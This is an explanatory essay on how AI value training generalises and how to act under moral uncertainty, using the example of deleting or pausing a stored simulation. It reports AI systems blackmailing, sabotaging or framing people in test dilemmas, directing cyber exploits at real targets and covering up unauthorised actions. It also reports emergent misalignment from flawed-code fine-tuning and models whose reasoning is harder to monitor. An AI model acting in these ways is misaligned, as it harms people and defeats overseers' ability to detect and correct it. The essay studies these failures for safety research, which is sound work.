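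The obvious fix was to train the model on the right behaviour in similar dilemmas, so the researchers produced about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have reached its goal unethically but did not. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three test dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is given in tokens (words or pieces of words).

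| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

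The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. In both sets of examples, the AI always did the right thing in situations nearly the same as those in the test. The examples in the third row also contained active reasoning about ethics and values, and they worked far better.

The last row is more surprising because the training looked so different from the test. In the training examples, a person described an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around the rules, and the model advised them. The model was not in danger, had no tools and took no action. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the answers rather than from training on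 conversations about ethics.

The advice training also did best on a broader automated audit, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas. It almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Direct training can thus do some harm, because it removes the misbehaviour that would reveal the problem and leaves most of the problem in place. As with goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, the training examples fitted both the intended lesson and a narrower one.

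The evidence does not establish that the model learned the reasons behind its values and applied them, as a judge might extend a rule by its purpose. The instructions that produced the best ethical reasoning for the test-like dilemmas also told the AI to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. A model that had learned only to defer to people would have passed all three tests. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their training data on the same dilemmas, which may make the best-scoring version look better than it is. The separate audit partly addresses this second problem but not the first.

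### Learning from documents and stories

Anthropic published an updated constitution for Claude in January 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* that it was meant to help the model reason about values in situations nobody had anticipated. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such a document from texts about it. They generated many texts discussing the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test dilemmas, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user.

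A large, carefully built set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and come from a model with different earlier training. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour continued to improve during that stage. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information did. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach a model that assistants make things up.

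The experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about values and committed less blackmail, which suggests they had learned to follow the document and not just recite it. But models gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned what Claude's values were supposed to be without fully adopting them as their own.

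As a simpler change, the researchers also added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats. The tools were never useful in those chats, but the model then improved faster on the test dilemmas. Varied examples seem to keep a model from tying good behaviour to one kind of setting.

### How well does this training usually carry over?

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

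The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious approaches carried over badly, and got their best results only after much trial and error. They tested particular kinds of misbehaviour in Sonnet and Haiku models, and did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Lindsey was describing general experience with newer, more capable models, not a measured failure rate.

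Other results suggest that training carries over better when researchers already know what failure they want to prevent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that AI agents invented against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models more than four times as large. This is good evidence that a value such as honesty can carry over to new conversations, though people had already decided what counted as each failure.

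### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Training sometimes changes far more than anyone intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (gave finished models further training) on examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

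The code was almost identical in the two versions, but the apparent reason for writing it differed. This is encouraging in one respect, because it means a model can respond to the intention behind an example as well as to its surface features. But the model then extended the bad intention to almost everything.

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, learned from its original training text. A malicious character would write harmful code for an unsuspecting user, so the easiest way for the model to learn this task is to become more like that character in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by looking at a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes with each word. Training on bad examples from four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of patterns in these numbers, and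 the patterns existed before the fine-tuning.

When the researchers blocked the patterns during fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had received no bad training raised misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the patterns changed the behaviour in both directions. The exact percentages matter less, since they depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. The researchers also found that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse, just as variety helped good behaviour to spread in Kutasov's experiments.

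In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Bad fine-tuning strengthened the patterns connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination. Further training on those human-written documents did not reliably make a model misbehave, but training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. This may be because a model trained on answers in a villain's voice learns to speak as a villain, rather than just that villains exist.

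This may still be consistent with Kutasov's success with stories, because those stories were about AIs and the researchers then trained the model on conversations. The stories may have changed what the model expected an AI assistant to be like, so that the later conversations brought out a better character.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the explanation based on characters for relying on complicated and subjective ways of defining patterns inside a model. It instead considers whether the original model already represented the bad examples and the later questions similarly, which would make the spread less mysterious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea. Misbehaviour spread unevenly across the test questions, and the model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning helped predict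 how badly it would answer afterwards. Both explanations could be right, since a model may represent a villain's advice on code and a villain's advice on medicine similarly because it associates them with the same character.

Either way, the cases a model treats as alike may differ from those people would group together. The experiments on 49 values in the first section also suggested this. Designers therefore can't rely on human judgments of similarity to predict how far a model will extend what it learns.

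### Cases without an answer key

Almost all of this evidence concerns the mildest kind of novelty, in which a model has to act on a settled verdict in an unfamiliar setting. An AI agent that finds a compromising email is in a new position, but nearly everyone already agrees that blackmail is wrong. The tests don't cover cases where the features behind a verdict no longer occur together, as happened with the signs of death, or where the model's picture of the world no longer contains the thing that people valued.

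Some new cases are difficult to test because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers can score a model on scrambled letters or blackmail, but not on whether deleting one of two identical minds is a harm. They could still check whether the model's answers are consistent. For example, if a model's answer is that deletion is harmless because the other copy survives, the answer or the reason should change when there is no other copy. Researchers could also test whether the answers change with the order of the cases or the language of the question.

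These checks work best if a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Beger and colleagues found that models' answers followed their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases examined, but those cases were small puzzles with visible solutions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Newer models may therefore extend concepts better while leaving less evidence of how they did it.

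A further problem for the account based on characters is that a model that has learned to behave like a decent assistant can draw on many examples of decent people resisting temptation, but few of anyone deciding what is owed to a copied mind. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models fall back on their original training text in situations that safety training doesn't cover, a model facing such a decision may rely on science fiction.

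## How should one act while it is unsettled whether a value applies?

People often have to act before anyone has settled whether a value applies. Suppose a company has stored a detailed simulation of a person and must decide whether to run it, pause it or delete it. The company doesn't know whether the concept of harm extends to the simulation. Running it costs 5 in electricity either way. Pausing it costs 1 in storage, but if harm is possible, the simulation also misses time it would otherwise have had, which brings the loss to 10. Deleting it costs nothing unless harm is possible, in which case the loss is 100. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

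| Act | Value if harm is possible | Value if it is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Pause | −10 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Run on | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The last column assumes a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.2 that harm is possible. The expected value of pausing is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8. This is the highest of any option, even though running the simulation would be best if harm were possible and deleting it would be best if harm were impossible.

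### Doing only what every extension allows

One cautious policy is to do only what every reasonable extension of the concept permits. This resembles a theory of vagueness in which a statement is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Similarly, an act would be definitely permissible if it is permissible under every reasonable extension of the concept.

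This policy may rule out every option. If only the best act is permissible, one extension rules out deleting, the other rules out continuing to run, and both rule out pausing. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a similar conflict for a machine that can steal insulin or wait. Stealing is best under the machine's utilitarian theory, but waiting is best under its absolute rule, so no plan is best under both.

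A looser standard sometimes helps. If an act is permissible whenever it loses no more than 10, the company may pause the simulation or run it, but not delete it. In other cases, a looser standard doesn't help. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) imagines a woman who has strong reasons for an abortion at a stage when it is indeterminate whether the fetus is a moral person. Her physician may have a duty to perform the abortion on one sharpening of "moral person" and a duty to refuse on another, but must either perform it or refuse.

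Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives a counterexample to the rule that, when no act is permissible on every sharpening, any act permissible on at least one will do. Alice is about to enter a cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be her. She can have that person receive $20,000 or $1, or have $100,000 go to her brother Bob. If the person will be her, she prefers the gift to Bob, because she will be there to see it and will feel a duty to him. If not, she would rather Bob got nothing and doesn't care how much the stranger gets. Choosing $1 is permissible on the second sharpening, but it would be absurd when she could choose $20,000.

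Bales therefore rules out any option if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. All three of the company's options pass this test. Bales leaves open whether it is reasonable to hedge by choosing an option, such as pausing, that isn't best on any sharpening. For people who accept hedging, he suggests adding up each option's values across the sharpenings. Deleting the simulation then scores −100, pausing it −11 and letting it run −10, so the company should let it run. Pausing ranked first earlier only because the possibility of harm had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

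### Weighting the extensions by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend weighting as the default policy. A person multiplies the value that each moral view gives an act by her credence in that view, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. Here that act is pausing. If she acted only on the likelier extension, she would delete the simulation and take a one-in-five chance of losing 100.

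The policy assumes that 0.2 is a credence in something that could be true. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares two people who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. One can't remember what he said. The other remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so the facts don't settle whether he promised. The first can look for witnesses, while the second seems to have nothing left to find out. If the simulation is like the second case, 0.2 may not be the probability of anything.

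Williams also thinks that people should weigh their uncertainty about facts but set aside their uncertainty about what is valuable. On this view, the company should weigh the chance that the simulation feels pain, but not the chance that harm is possible without any feeling. MacAskill and colleagues weigh both. Their position is attractive because it seems a mistake to choose an act that is wrong on every view one takes seriously when another act is acceptable on all of them, even if the first act happens to be right.

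*Should you go with your best guess?* raises another worry, that a precise credence may be arbitrary. In this example the exact figure hardly matters, because pausing has the highest expected value for any credence between about 1% and 44%. The result depends more on the scale the company uses to measure the values.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Harry, who can't decide whether animals matter as much as people. On the ordinary view he started with, a unit of animal welfare is worth a ten-thousandth of a unit of human welfare. He could make the two equal by raising the value of animal welfare or by lowering the value of human welfare. Taken alone, the two versions rank every choice the same way. But with the book's figures, Harry should stop eating chicken once his credence in equality passes about 1% if he raises the value of animal welfare, and about 99% if he lowers the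 value of human welfare.

The result of a worked example in *Accounting for Context* (2026) also depends on how a theory's scores are scaled. A robot chooses between two rooms by weighting two moral theories, with weights that depend on the context. The utilitarian theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while the duty-based theory scores the left room 0 and the right room 3. After weighting, the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. Dividing the duty-based scores by ten would change none of that theory's own verdicts, but the left room would then win by 0.2 to 0.12.

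This problem is milder when two extensions agree about nearly everything. If both assign the same values to electricity and to harm to ordinary people, those values provide a common scale, and only the simulation's place on it is uncertain.

Rules that need no common scale have problems too. The simplest is to follow whichever view seems most likely, but Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every view the person takes seriously. For example, the company might find one extension more likely in spring and the other more likely in autumn. If each choice gains 1 by the extension the company follows and loses 3 by the other, the company ends the year 2 worse off by both. Gustafsson extends the objection to several other rules, including some that MacAskill and colleagues recommend when views share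 no scale.

### Guarding against the worst case

A company that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would compare the worst outcome of each option (−100, −10 and −5) and run the simulation. This policy doesn't require estimating any probabilities, which is useful if nobody can defend an estimate. But the company would still run the simulation if the chance of harm were one in a million, when deleting would have an expected loss of only 0.0001.

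The choice also depends on which extensions are on the list. Suppose someone adds a third, on which running the simulation keeps a person in constant distress, valued at −200. The worst outcomes are now −100 for deleting, −10 for pausing and −200 for running on, so the company would have to pause, however far-fetched the new extension was.

A similar problem arises for philosophers who presented vegetarianism as the morally safe choice because hardly any view seemed to forbid it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, on some views, it is good to bring happy animals into existence, and buying meat from well-treated animals does this by increasing demand. For someone who gives such a view any credence, no diet is free of moral risk.

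People who disagree about digital minds worry about different disasters. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some present AI systems may well have wellbeing, that the uncertainty about this may be permanent, and that lowering an AI's wellbeing without an offsetting benefit would be wrong. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current systems are unlikely to be conscious and that granting them personhood would be disastrous. Protecting simulations is different from granting them personhood, but we can't use a worst-case rule to decide how far to go with either until we decide which of these dangers to include.

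### Asking first

The company could also try to find out whether harm is possible. With a completely reliable answer, it could run the simulation if harm is possible and delete it otherwise. If the answer costs 0.5, the expected value is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 − 0.5 = −1.5, which is better than any of the three acts without an answer. The answer would be worth buying at any price below 1.8.

Real advice is imperfect, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter morally. A perfect answer to that question would be worth $3.7 million to her. Learning the majority opinion of philosophers would be worth $2.3 million if that opinion is right 90% of the time, and about $0.3 million if it is right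 75% of the time. At 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers said.

For the simulation, an adviser who is right 90% of the time raises the expected value to −2.72 after the fee, barely better than pausing without advice. If this adviser says harm is impossible, the company should still pause, because a 2.7% chance of losing 100 remains. An adviser who is right less than about 76% of the time is no use, since the company should pause whatever the adviser says.

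Advisers may also disagree, or the wording of the question may sway them, as it swayed participants in Turri and Turri's experiments on lying. If no fact settles whether harm extends to the simulation, an adviser can't discover the answer, though she may still offer good reasons for deciding one way.

AI researchers have studied a version of this policy in which a machine asks a person for help. The need for help is clearest where some mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. By this measure, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

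*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that may face two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster. The agent cannot safely learn which is which by trial and error, so it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent can perform nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often.

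The long run may be very long, because the guarantee weakens as situations vary along more dimensions. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent might learn much faster in practice.

A more serious limitation for value concepts is how the agent decides when to ask. It measures how far a situation is from earlier ones and assumes that what it has learned carries over to similar situations, but two situations can look alike and differ in the one respect that matters. The anaesthetic robot, for example, would have had no reason to ask about a patient who was awake but paralysed. The proof also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it is of little help if the mentor is just as unsure about the simulation.

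Language models can respond to uncertainty by abstaining, which means declining to commit to one answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports progress on this for tasks that leave out necessary details. The paper's test counts a response to an ambiguous question as abstention if the model asks for clarification or presents several points of view. Either response is often good behaviour in a model that gives advice. But a system in charge of the simulation can't both delete it and keep it, and while the system waits for clarification, the simulation is either running or paused.

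### Acts that nobody can undo

Pausing had the highest expected value only because the company could restart the simulation later. If the only computer able to run it were about to be scrapped, pausing would also lose 100 in the case where harm is possible. The expected value of pausing would fall to −20.8, slightly worse than deleting, and continuing the simulation would be the best choice without further advice.

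The permanence of deletion also counts against it when better information is coming. If the credence that harm is possible is only 0.01, deleting now has the highest expected value, at −1, compared with −1.09 for pausing and −5 for continuing to run the simulation. But suppose the losses from pausing or running build up evenly over ten months, and after one month the company will get a free and reliable answer about whether harm is possible. It can then run the simulation for the other nine months if harm is possible, or delete it if not.

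| First step | Value if harm is possible | Value if it is not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | −100 | 0 | −1 |
| Pause until the answer arrives | −5.5 | −0.1 | −0.154 |
| Run until the answer arrives | −5 | −0.5 | −0.545 |

Deleting drops from first place to last, although its value and the chance of harm have not changed. The other two options have improved because the company can still act on the answer.

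A reversible act can still do permanent harm. A prison can release an innocent person after ten years but can't give the years back. Likewise, if the concept of harm applies to the simulation, each month on pause may be a real loss, so a company that keeps it paused while waiting for better evidence is not avoiding the moral question.

### Settling the matter by decision

If there is no fact about whether a concept applies, people can decide how far to extend it. Williams argues that someone making this choice must decide for future cases as well as the present one. If she treats her ambiguous words to Mary as a promise, she should treat similar words as a promise next time. Nobody can show that she chose wrongly without taking sides on the same unsettled question, but she may still feel uneasy because she could as easily have chosen the opposite.

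Groups can make such decisions openly. In one of Dougherty's examples, it is indeterminate whether a noisy party may go on until 11.30 p.m. The residents then agree unanimously to allow noise until midnight, which makes the party clearly permissible. The agreement works because each resident gives up their own claim to quiet. It would not work for a being whose moral status is in doubt, because other people can't give up that being's claims. So a company and its customers can't make it permissible to delete simulations by agreeing that simulations have no moral status, though they can bind themselves not to delete any.

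Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the everyday idea of chance with the mathematical concept of a probability measure, which suits the needs of statisticians. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) follows a method of asking what purposes a concept should serve and then revising it to serve them better. People may also change concepts without noticing. As *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out, anyone who picks a numerical measure of fairness for an AI system helps determine what counts as fair.

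Legislatures can make a new definition binding. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. Such a law could keep people responsible for what their machines do, but it would not show that a simulation cannot be harmed, since dogs can be harmed even though they are not legal persons.

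The main danger of stipulating a definition is that it may serve whoever stipulates it. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) accept that some professions need central control over their concepts. For example, doctors benefit from the World Health Organization's standard classification of diseases. But they argue that nobody should have the power to impose concepts on a whole society. A government with that power could reshape the idea of legitimacy and so manufacture the consent that is supposed to limit its power. They recall Victor Klemperer's account of how the Nazis narrowed "heroism" to military bravery, mostly through repetition in newspapers, radio and schoolbooks. An openly stated definition is at least easier to challenge than one spread this way.

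People also need a reason to accept a new definition. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that greater precision is generally not enough of a reason outside fields that already aim for it, and that anyone revising a concept should look at what it does for the people who use it. A definition of harm that covered only beings with human bodies would be more precise than the ordinary concept, but it would not protect animals.

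The company that pays to store the simulation has a motive to define harm narrowly, while a company that sells simulated companions might profit from a broad definition. A legislature could have people who gain nothing from either definition choose one and review it as evidence accumulates. In the meantime, it could let companies pause simulations but not delete them, so that a later change in the definition could still protect the simulations that exist now.
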